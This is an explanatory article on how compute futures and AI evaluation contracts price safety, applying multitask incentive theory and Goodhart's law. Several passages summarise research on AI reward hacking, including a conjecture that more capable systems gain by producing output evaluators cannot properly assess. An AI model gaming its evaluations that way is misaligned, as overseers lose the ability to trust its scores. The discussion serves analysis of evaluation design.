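# Pricing safety and wider social benefits in markets for AI compute and AI evaluation

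## What compute markets and evaluation markets sell

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, and developers who do not own enough rent more. The usual unit of rental is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip. A compute market is any arrangement that allocates this capacity by price.

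Testing AI models has also become a paid service. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not build, and an evaluation market is any arrangement in which someone earns money by testing, scoring or certifying models. Buyers in both markets pay for things they can count or read, such as hours of chip time, a score or a finished report. People also want models that will not help someone attack a hospital's computers, and test reports that are true. The terms of the sale determine whether anyone earns money by supplying these qualities.

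### How compute changes hands

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees futures exchanges, distinguishes on-demand, spot, reserved and committed purchases in the compute rental market in its August 2026 *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Spot customers rent spare capacity, usually at a discount, and the provider can reclaim it. Reserved and committed customers promise to pay for a block of chips over months or years. Sellers can also auction capacity, and auction rules differ in which benefits they count besides the bid.

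The CFTC's preliminary view is that most of the money moves through private deals at undisclosed prices. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in a CME Group press release (2026) that two companies could buy the same GPU capacity at wildly different prices and never find out. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the world's installed AI chips provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Such a wide range is a sign of how little anyone can observe, and the estimate values all installed chips, not just the rents customers pay.

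Compute also resembles electricity in that nobody can store it. If a GPU sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. A developer that expects a shortage next spring cannot stockpile GPU-hours now, so it must either reserve chips early or find some other protection against a price rise.

Futures offer that protection. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, and on that date the two sides settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes a natural pairing in which a data-centre operator sells futures to lock in rental revenue and an AI developer buys them to cap rental costs. Traders with no chips or models can take either side.

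### What a price can leave out

Four terms help in judging any such market.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a training run is worth $10 million to a developer and costs $8 million in rent, while the finished model will make fraud easier and so impose $3 million of expected losses on strangers. The developer gains $2 million and goes ahead. Everyone taken together loses $1 million. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is the point.)

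A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers is an example. If the research costs $1 million and would save ten developers $200,000 each, it is worth doing, but no single developer has reason to pay for it alone.

*Measured output* means a result that a buyer can observe well enough to pay for it. GPU-hours are an example, because the provider's billing system counts them. An *unpriced goal* is something people value that earns its producer no payment under the scheme being discussed. If an evaluator spends an extra week looking for a danger not listed in the contract and the fee stays the same, that week serves an unpriced goal. The same goal would be priced under a contract that paid for the extra week.

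The phrase "wider social benefits" also needs to be made specific, because a market can serve one benefit and damage another. One such benefit is open research. A university group that publishes the flaw it found in a popular model pays the same hourly rent as a company that keeps such a flaw secret, although thousands of other people can use the published result. Another is access for poorer users. A health ministry with a small budget may bid against an investment bank for the same chips, and the bids reflect what each can afford as well as how much good the chips would do.

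The price of compute already includes part of its environmental cost. The rent has to cover the data centre's electricity bill, but it covers carbon emissions and the strain on local water only where a law or tax makes the operator pay for them. The hourly rate for a GPU does not reflect gains or losses to workers who are not party to the rental, such as a translator who loses commissions to a model the rental made possible, or a nurse whose paperwork shrinks because of that model.

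### One futures contract, clause by clause

CME Group, which runs exchanges for crude oil, grain and many other commodities, announced two compute futures on 11 August 2026. One tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other tracks the rental price of its successor, the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gives the contract terms, which are identical apart from the chip.

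| Clause | Term | Practical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Silicon Data's rental index for the H100 or the B200 | Identifies the chip |
| Size | 730 GPU-hours | One chip running without a break for an average month (8,760 hours a year, divided by 12) |
| Price unit | Dollars and cents per GPU-hour, in steps of $0.01 | Each one-cent step is worth $7.30 per contract |
| Settlement | Financial | The parties exchange cash and never a chip |
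| End of trading | Last business day of the contract month | A separate contract for each month |
| Months on offer | 36 in a row | Protection up to three years ahead |
| Large negotiated trades | Five contracts or more, with a 15-minute reporting window | Big parties can deal privately, then disclose |
| Fee on the electronic platform | $3.65 for members, $5.50 for others | Between half a cent and three-quarters of a cent per GPU-hour |

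If a buyer agrees to a price *F* and the index is *S* at settlement, the buyer of *N* contracts receives 730 × *N* × (*S* − *F*) dollars, or pays if the result is negative. Suppose a developer plans to rent 1,000 H100s for a month and buys 1,000 contracts at a hypothetical price of $2.50. If the index settles at $3.00, the developer receives $365,000, which offsets the higher rent and keeps its net bill at about $1.825 million. If the index settles at $2.00 instead, the developer pays $365,000 but its rent is lower, so its net bill is the same.

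That works only if the developer's rent moves with the index. If its supplier charges $3.20 while the index is at $3.00, the developer is $146,000 short. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* raises this difficulty, since GPU capacity varies by chip, location and contract terms. The choice of index makes the problem worse for some users. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indexes measure hourly on-demand rentals from "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and exclude "hyperscalers", the giant general-purpose providers. A developer with a three-year reservation at a hyperscaler would therefore be hedging its long-term price with an index of hourly prices at other companies.

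CME's specification contains no terms on who uses the chips, what they use them for, whether the model is tested, whether the research is published or where the electricity comes from. A hospital group training a diagnostic model, a gang training a voice-cloning tool and a speculator who has never rented a GPU would all receive the same payment for the same price move. The fee schedule does distinguish between customers, but by exchange membership and type of trade.

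The holder of a cash-settled compute futures contract never receives a GPU, so the contract has no use of compute to restrict. Cloud providers can set conditions on use in their rental agreements, where they can refuse a customer or forbid an activity, and governments can set them in law. Anyone who wants compute prices to reflect safety therefore has to influence the rental market, and futures prices would then reflect the change in rental prices.

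### The CFTC's review

US law lets an exchange list a new future either by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies or by asking for approval. Either way, the contract must be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, meeting that test depends mostly on how hard the reference price is to manipulate. A trader who holds 10,000 of CME's contracts gains $73,000 for every cent the index rises, and so has an incentive to push it up.

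The CFTC asked the public how someone might do so. It mentioned a provider who adjusts a posted rate, moves capacity on or off a venue that feeds the index, or declines to trade while the index provider is collecting prices. It also asked whether it should permit a contract whose settlement price comes from data it cannot observe or verify. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the agency had more than 100 responses by late October.

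Some of those responses criticized CME's choice of index. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that draws on the *Financial Times* and *The Information*, describes a submission by Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the start-up Compute Desk. Bahou warned that on-demand rentals are a small, thin market in which moving the price costs little. His point about on-demand rentals is sound, but he sells a competing index, built from private deals for bulk reserved capacity. Those deals account for most of the money in the market, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies can trade with one another to create an impression of demand, a problem that could affect either index.

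The CFTC also asked how to protect the people who trade. Those questions cover money laundering, customer identity checks, risk disclosure and safeguards for retail traders, and another set deals with perpetual futures, which have no fixed end date. The statute describes the public's interest in futures markets chiefly as managing risk and discovering prices, so a focus on prices and traders is unsurprising. The CFTC asked whether futures would change how providers allocate capacity among purchasers, but none of its questions cover what purchasers do with that capacity or mention AI safety.

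Access to compute is the only wider benefit mentioned, and only as background. The CFTC cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can get large amounts of it. This could plausibly work, since a public futures price would help lenders value GPUs as collateral, cheaper loans could pay for more chips, and more chips could lower rents. But hedging itself only makes rents predictable, so a research group that cannot afford $2.50 an hour would not benefit from locking in that price.

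CME had planned to open trading in compute futures on 5 October 2026. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was already complaining in August about the length of the CFTC's review, while the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product. On 21 September the CFTC extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). On 4 November CME agreed to another 60 days, which would end around 8 January 2027 if counted from 9 November, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Public reports up to early December 2026 show neither an approval nor a rejection.

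Trading has begun elsewhere. On 3 December Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on a venue that operates under EU rules with a licence from the Cyprus securities regulator. The contracts settle in dollars against four of the company's indexes, which cover reserved rentals of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and only professional members of the venue can trade them. The announcement gives no trading volumes, so it is too early to say whether anyone can hedge much there. In it, Patrick Gruhn, whose company Perpetuals supplies the technology, cites the growing backlash against new data centres as a reason compute prices will be unstable and firms will need to hedge. In this small example, an external cost reaches the market as price risk, and the contract compensates its holder for that risk but pays nothing to the residents who object to the data centres.

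### What the buyer of an evaluation gets

Evaluation contracts are less standardized than futures. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for four weeks before releasing a model, to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks. They would agree on the model version, the depth of access, the list of tests, the deadline, the fee and the right to publish. The evaluator then runs the tests and delivers a report or a score, and the developer pays.

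Developers buy evaluations, and governments also pay for testing, as the United Kingdom does through its AI Security Institute. A company choosing a model for its staff may want an independent opinion first, and an insurer or investor could buy one for the same reason. These buyers have different interests. The company that will use the model suffers if the report is wrong, at least where the error affects its business. A developer may want accurate results so it can fix the model, or may mainly want a favourable report to show others. Who should choose and pay the evaluator is a separate question.

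In all these cases, the public has an interest in the report being accurate about dangers to people who will never see it. That accuracy is hard to write into a contract because, on the day of delivery, a careful report that finds no serious danger can look much the same as a careless one that finds none. The difference may show up a year later in an incident, or never. The buyer can check the deadline, the number of tests and the length of the document, so the fee rewards these, and evaluators can shift their effort towards them and away from searching for unexpected dangers. Economists call this the multitask problem.

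A price index faces a similar difficulty, because Silicon Data, like an evaluator, sells measurements of something it did not make. It also has a potential conflict of interest, because its backer, the trading firm DRW, plans to trade the CME contracts with three teams, according to 金融界. Nothing suggests that DRW has influenced the index. But futures traders have protections that the public lacks in evaluation. An index error that enriches the buyer of a future costs the seller the same amount, so one party to the contract always has a reason to complain, and the exchange has a legal duty to prevent manipulation. When an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the developer can release it and the evaluator is still paid, while the people who bear the risk have no contract under which to object.

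## Predicting which goals a payment scheme will neglect

The standard model of the multitask problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers bonuses for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected bonuses to make teachers give up curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the skills on the test. The model identifies when the opponents would be right, and its conditions apply equally to an evaluator on a four-week contract or a developer with a limited stock of chips.

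### The 1991 model

A principal pays an agent, who divides effort among several tasks at a private cost that rises with effort. The principal sees noisy signals of some of these efforts and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of signal. The noise makes pay depend partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. Unlike most earlier models, this one also lets the agent do some work willingly, without extra pay.

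Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the agent does some of both, the best pay rate for task 1 is

w* = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task. C11 and C22 are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises, *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the signal. C12 is how much one more unit of either task raises the marginal cost of the other. The tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive and complements if it is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also uses this distinction in discussing rewards for AI.

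As in the older one-task models, the denominator lowers the rate when the signal is noisy. The subtraction in the numerator is new. When the tasks are substitutes, it lowers the right rate for task 1 as task 2 becomes more valuable, and that rate can reach zero even if the principal measures task 1 perfectly.

### A worked example

Leave out noise, write *k* for C12, and let the cost of effort be (e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2. The agent earns *w* per unit of measured effort e1. Nobody pays for e2, but the agent cares about it, and that motive is worth 1 per unit. The agent therefore maximises

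w·e1 + e2 − (e1² + e2²)/2 − k·e1·e2

At the best choice, one more unit of each effort costs exactly what it brings in, so e1 + k·e2 = w and e2 + k·e1 = 1. Solving the pair gives

e1 = (w − k)/(1 − k²) and e2 = (1 − k·w)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither is negative. Society values e1 at 1 and e2 at 3 (the agent's own motive is part of the 3), so net social value is e1 + 3·e2 minus the cost of effort. The payment drops out because the principal loses what the agent gains.

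| Pay rate *w* | Efforts (e1, e2) with *k* = 0.5 | Net social value | Efforts (e1, e2) with *k* = −0.5 | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | 2.5 | (1.33, 1.67) | 5.17 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 2 | (2, 2) | 6 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | (3.33, 2.67) | 6.67 |

With *k* = 0.5, raising the pay rate by 1 increases e1 by 1.33 and reduces e2 by 0.67. A rate of 1 matches the value of each unit of e1 to society, but society does worse than at a rate of 0.5 because the gain in e1 does not make up for the loss of e2. At a rate of 2, the unmeasured work (e2) stops. Rates can plausibly exceed a task's social value, because a developer's revenue from a better model includes revenue from customers taken from rivals, which benefits the developer much more than everyone else.

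With *k* = −0.5, both efforts rise with pay because doing more of one makes the other easier. The formula for w* reduces here to 1 − 2k because the agent's own motive already covers 1 of the 3 units of value in e2. The best rate is therefore 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Overpaying is possible even with complements, and at a rate of 3 net social value is back down to 6. Noise also lowers the best rate, from 2 to about 1.14 if rσ² is 1.

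### What *k* means for a developer

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute into e1 for capability research, which makes models more powerful, e2 for safety research, and the rest for serving customers. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so more for one use means less for another. In the reference scenario, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent.

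Those numbers make it cheap to expand safety research and tempting to cut it. The scenario assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute. A lab that handed the whole safety share to capability research would go from 50 to 55 percent and speed up by about 5 percent. A lab that doubled its safety share at capability's expense would slow down by about 5 percent. (The scenario is a set of assumptions, and real labs may face a different trade-off.)

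The size of *k* depends partly on the compute market. If a developer could rent any number of extra chips at a steady price, more capability research would not make chips for safety research more expensive, and the two would compete only for staff and managers' time. When chips are scarce, they compete for compute as well. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Scarcity also creates competition between organizations. When customers pay more for capable models, developers bid up the price of GPU-hours, including for university safety groups.

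For some safety research, *k* is negative. Gan allows for safety work that also advances capability, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could plausibly do both. A market that pays for capability will supply some of this work anyway. But searching for a rare danger that no customer would notice uses chips and may bring no return. No single *k* fits all safety work, so someone designing a subsidy would do better to list the kinds separately and fund those that compete with paid work.

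It is also easy to confuse *k* with complementarity in benefits. A powerful model may be worth much more to society if it is safe, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that only interactions in the agent's costs enter the formula directly. The developer shifts chips towards safety if doing so is cheap or if someone pays for it, not merely because society would gain.

### Distorted measures

The example uses a measure that captures one task perfectly and the other not at all. Most real scores reflect every task to some degree, but in the wrong proportions. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even if the agent does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, separates two faults in a measure. Risk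 is variation in the measure that the agent does not control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that raise the objective.

A simple case puts a number on distortion. Drop the agent's own motive, set *k* to zero and keep society's values of 1 and 3. Let a score give weight y1 to the first task and y2 to the second. The agent divides effort in the proportion y1 to y2, and the pay rate changes only the total. With the best possible pay rate, the scheme achieves this fraction of the greatest possible net value:

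(y1 + 3·y2)² / (10 × (y1² + y2²))

A score that counts only the first task achieves 10 percent, while one that counts both equally achieves 80 percent, even though its weights are still wrong. So a buyer of evaluations can gain more from giving a missing quality even a rough weight than from making an existing test more precise. A benchmark that returns the same number every time has little risk but may still be badly distorted.

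### From employees to AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this reasoning to AI training. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour but, like a contract, leaves things out. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. The multitask remedy is to reward arriving quickly less than the designer could, so that the weak and unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect.

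The parallel with AI systems is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary may teach well out of conscience, whereas an AI system has no such motive unless training has produced one. If the motive for e2 in the worked example were zero, a fixed wage would produce nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but that a conflict appears once the formula differs from what people want. In an evaluation market, a published score can then distort the behavior of the developer's staff and, if they train the model to raise the score, the behavior of the model too.

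*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns the idea into an index for predicting which qualities an AI system will neglect. For a quality that society weights at W and the score weights at R, the index is λ·R/W + (1 − λ), where λ is the extent to which the score, rather than the intended goal, drives behaviour. If λ is 0.8, a quality with R = 2 and W = 1 has an index of 1.8. A quality with R = 1 and W = 3 has an index of 0.47, so the system can neglect it even though the test covers it. Any quality outside the test has R = 0 and therefore an index of 0.2, the lowest possible. The paper proves that the system gives such qualities at most the ideal effort.

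The proof assumes a fixed budget of effort, and therefore assumes that qualities compete for it. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a tested quality can also improve a related untested one, which reduces the neglect. They also argue that testing falls behind as AI systems gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so the tested share of interactions shrinks towards zero unless testing budgets grow with the square of the number of tools. This is a useful warning to anyone who prices evaluations per tool. But the count weights trivial and dangerous interactions equally, and an evaluator who tests the dangerous pairs first could cover most of the risk with a small share of the tests.

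### When to expect neglect

A goal is at risk when three conditions hold together.

A payment scheme makes neglect of a goal worse only if the goal competes with paid work for effort, chips or money. In the worked example, this means *k* is positive. If *k* is zero, raising pay for e1 leaves e2 at 1, which is below the ideal because nobody pays for e2, but no lower than before. A designer should distinguish these two problems, because weakening the pay for e1 helps only when *k* is positive.

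The buyer must also be unable to measure the goal well enough to pay for it, as when a danger becomes known only after the buyer has paid the evaluator.

Finally, nothing else rewards the goal strongly enough. Conscience, reputation and legal liability all act like extra pay for e2. If liability added 2 to the agent's motive in the worked example, with *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, the efforts would move from (2, 0) to (0.67, 2.67) and net social value would rise from 0 to 4. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job or a bad conscience. A robot with the same contract as its reward function knocks the vase over.

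For the evaluator with the four-week cyberattack contract, the search for unlisted dangers already meets the first two conditions, so the prediction depends on what else rewards that search. An evaluator will search to protect its reputation if it expects its mistakes to become public. It has less reason to search if it expects its reports to stay confidential, unless its staff care about finding such dangers. Careful record-keeping is less likely to be neglected, because good records probably also make the listed tests quicker.

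### Remedies and their costs

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) describes Holmström's move from models of pay alone to models in which firms also use many non-financial instruments. The multitask model implies at least four remedies, only two of which work through the pay rate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a home. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. Buyers of commercial buildings do use deadline clauses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to these buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a late-delivery penalty in an evaluation contract is safe only if the client can tell whether the testing was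 thorough.

Weakening the reward reduces output. In the worked example, the agent produces no e1 at a rate of 0.5. The remedy also depends on the agent having its own motive to work, because an agent without one would produce nothing for a fixed fee. Someone must also be able to set the rate. A client can do this in an evaluation contract, but in a compute market the reward for capability comes from millions of customers, so weakening it requires a tax or a rule.

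The principal can **separate the jobs**, giving all the easily measured work to one agent who is paid by results and the rest to another who is paid a flatter wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this division is best in a simple setting with two identical workers. In the worked example with *k* = 0.5, if one agent does e1 at a rate of 1 and another with the same motive does e2, each supplies 1 unit and net social value is 3, against 2.5 for the best single job.

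Separating the tasks does not make anyone pay for e2, which stays far below its ideal level. It also loses the benefit of complementarity. With *k* = −0.5, the single job is worth up to 6.67, while the two separate jobs are still worth only 3. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can divide up tasks, because speed and care often belong to the same piece of work. If a separate safety team at an AI developer draws on the common pool of chips, it still competes with capability research, so it needs its own compute budget as well as its own manager.

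If the principal in the worked example could measure e2, it could pay 2 per unit for e2 and 1 per unit for e1. The agent would then supply 3 units of e2 and none of e1. Net social value would be 4.5, the highest possible with *k* = 0.5. That is 2 units more than the best scheme without the measure achieves, so a measure that costs more than 2 units is not worth buying.

Where no test exists, an informed judgement may be enough. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied bonuses that depend on a manager's opinion. A firm can refuse to pay a bonus it owes because no court can check an opinion, but the value of the continuing relationship restrains it. Baker and colleagues found that more accurate objective measures can sometimes justify giving opinion more weight, because they make the relationship more valuable. A developer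 should not award such a bonus to its own evaluator, because it may value a favourable report more than a thorough one.

A principal can also reduce the incentive to neglect unmeasured work by forbidding outside activities that compete with it. Suppose an hour of testing is worth $100 to a client, and the evaluator can also do consulting, at a rate that starts at $150 an hour and falls steadily by $10 for each hour worked. If the contract pays only $20 an hour for testing, the evaluator consults for 13 hours and earns $1,105. Testing for those hours would have been worth $1,300 to the client, so the two together gain from a ban on consulting. If the contract pays $60 an hour, the evaluator consults for 9 hours and earns $945. Testing for those hours would have been worth only $900, so a ban would leave the two worse off overall.

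Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect the strictest limits on side work where performance is hard to measure and pay is flat. An evaluator on a fixed fee needs tighter limits than one whose pay depends on the quality of its testing. A ban can also exclude useful work. In one of their cases, the principal forbids the more valuable of two side activities because that one would take up too much of the agent's time.

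### Gaming and Goodhart's law

An agent can neglect unmeasured work and still have an accurate score, because it did the measured work. Gaming is different because the agent manipulates the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. In slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) lists misaligned measures and easily manipulated ones as separate cases.

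If a second evaluator runs fresh questions of the same kind under secure conditions, an honest score should roughly hold up and a gamed one should fall. A score that holds up is still no evidence against neglect, because neglect can be detected only by testing a quality the first score left out.

A higher pay rate also encourages gaming. Suppose the agent earns *w* per point and can add *g* points to the score by manipulation, at a cost of *g*². The agent games until one more point costs as much as it earns, at *g* = *w*/2, which wastes *w*²/4. Doubling the pay rate therefore quadruples the waste. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manipulation can lower the best pay rate in exactly the same way as noise does.

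Goodhart's law covers both problems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 version, statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a regulator finds that developers with high test scores also have good safety practices, because well-run companies manage both, and starts paying for scores. If *k* is positive, every developer raises its score and cuts its unmeasured safety work. The regulator would then be wrong to infer good safety practices from high scores, even though every score is accurate.

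*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The measure may match the goal only loosely, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The match may hold in ordinary cases and fail in extreme ones. The measure may correlate with the goal without causing it. For example, careful evaluators may write long reports, but padding a report does not make the testing careful. The fourth mechanism, the adversarial one, is gaming.

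The damage depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of gaps, with harm more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and found that this does not change the nature of the effect when large values of both the gap and the goal are very rare. A buyer choosing the top-scoring model out of many may therefore be safer with a test that is slightly wrong about every model than with one that is usually right but occasionally gives a dangerous model a very high score.

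Wang and Huang conjecture that the balance between neglect and gaming shifts as AI systems become more capable. In their account, a weak system does best by working on whatever the test rewards, while a system above some capability threshold gains more by producing output that the evaluator cannot assess properly. They have only a partial argument that this threshold exists. If it does, adding tests would help with systems below it, but systems above it could degrade the tests faster than evaluators improve them.

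## Estimating how much safety buyers already pay for

Buyers of AI sometimes pay for safety without a subsidy. A travel agency whose chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking can lose business, so it has a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. A subsidy for that kind of safety might only replace money the agency would have spent anyway. Before putting a price on a safety goal, a market designer needs to know how much buyers already spend on it and which harms that spending doesn't address.

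### One provider and several competing firms

The travel agency comes from Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models a single provider of a language model and several competing firms that buy access to it. The model lowers each firm's production costs, but it also causes accidents that cost the firm customers or fines. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to buy, meaning examples that train the model to avoid errors.
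2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and demand sets the prices.

A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The firm buys *k* examples and the provider buys *n*. The accident costs that training can remove are proportional to *b*, and *a* represents all other costs. A higher β makes accidents fall faster as the amount of data grows. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the provider's general examples help a firm less than examples from its own business.

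Suppose a firm's yearly accident losses are $1 billion divided by its effective number of examples (so β is 1), and each example costs it $10. The firm stops buying when one more example would save less than $10, which happens at 10,000 examples and $100,000 of remaining losses. If ρ is 0.5, a million examples from the provider count as 1,000 of the firm's own, so the firm buys only 9,000. Four million count as 2,000, so the firm buys 8,000. The finished product is equally safe in both cases, and the provider would need to supply more than 100 million examples to make it safer. Tsoy therefore finds that subsidising the firms raises safety when they buy data themselves, and that subsidising the provider raises it when they don't.

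Competition leads the firms to buy more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. According to the formulas, with five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm's target is 1.9 times the level that is best for industry profit. It is 9 percent above the level that is best for firms and consumers together, if accidents do no direct harm to consumers. With weaker substitutes (0.5), the target is 1.5 times the industry's best level and 3 percent below the joint one. But adding competitors does not increase the safety data each firm buys, because each firm then sells less and gains less from cutting its accident costs.

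The provider, by contrast, pays the full cost of its safety data before bargaining begins and then receives only part of what the data saves the firms. Suppose the provider's bargaining power gives it half the gains, ρ is 0.5 and the firms still buy some data themselves. With a flat subscription fee, the provider buys about a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit. With a fee per token (the unit of text that a language model processes), it buys about an eighth in the five-firm example with close substitutes. The firms would be better off jointly paying for more, but they bargain one at a time.

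Minimum standards can raise safety in this model and never lower it. A standard for the finished product has no effect if it is below what firms would choose anyway. A stricter one makes them buy more data, and may make the provider buy more too. But it reduces profits, so firms may stop using the provider's model if the standard is too strict. A strict standard for the provider can drive it out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which requires an audit that measures safety accurately.

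Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It assumes that accidents decline smoothly as training data grows and that firms bear the cost of those accidents. Neither assumption can be relied on for rare, unprecedented disasters. The model also contains no measurements from real firms, so an estimate would require finding accident costs and data prices.

### When a weak standard reduces safety

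*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a similar supply chain and reaches a less reassuring result. In the simplest version, a provider builds an AI model to some safety level, and a specialist can then raise that level while adapting the model for customers. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. The table shows the results for an even split.

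| Minimum for provider | Minimum for specialist | Provider builds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so any safety the provider builds reaches the final product and earns revenue. A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone removes that incentive, because if the provider builds no safety, the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Building none saves the provider 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.005 in revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter.

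Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both sides a share, some minimum backfires in this way. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the provider's share is larger. If the two can choose the split after learning of the 0.49 minimum, the provider gets about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

The last row of the table shows that minimums for both companies can double safety and raise both profits. Each company would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do it, so the regulation helps by requiring both to invest. In a version that also includes performance, Laufer and colleagues found that both companies exceed their minimums when safety and performance are complements, which is the case of negative *k* in the multitask model.

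Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring in the newer model to its different cost formula and its explicit treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain matters a great deal. If the costs are the same as in the table, but the companies negotiate a flat fee after the provider has invested and split the gains equally, the provider builds 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, giving a final safety of 0.75. Requiring the specialist to meet a minimum below 0.75 then changes nothing, because a provider that built less would raise the specialist's costs and so receive a lower fee.

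A regulator who plans to set standards only for companies that adapt models should therefore check how those companies pay their providers. Such standards are more likely to backfire under a revenue share agreed in advance than under a fee negotiated over a finished model. Many small firms probably pay a list price and never negotiate, so neither arrangement describes them well.

### Harm to people who are not customers

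In both models, safety earns money because the seller loses revenue or pays a cost when its product is unsafe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, why this incentive often fails. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is a system that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The customer may want the very feature that harms the people depicted, and in that case demand rewards the seller for making the system less safe.

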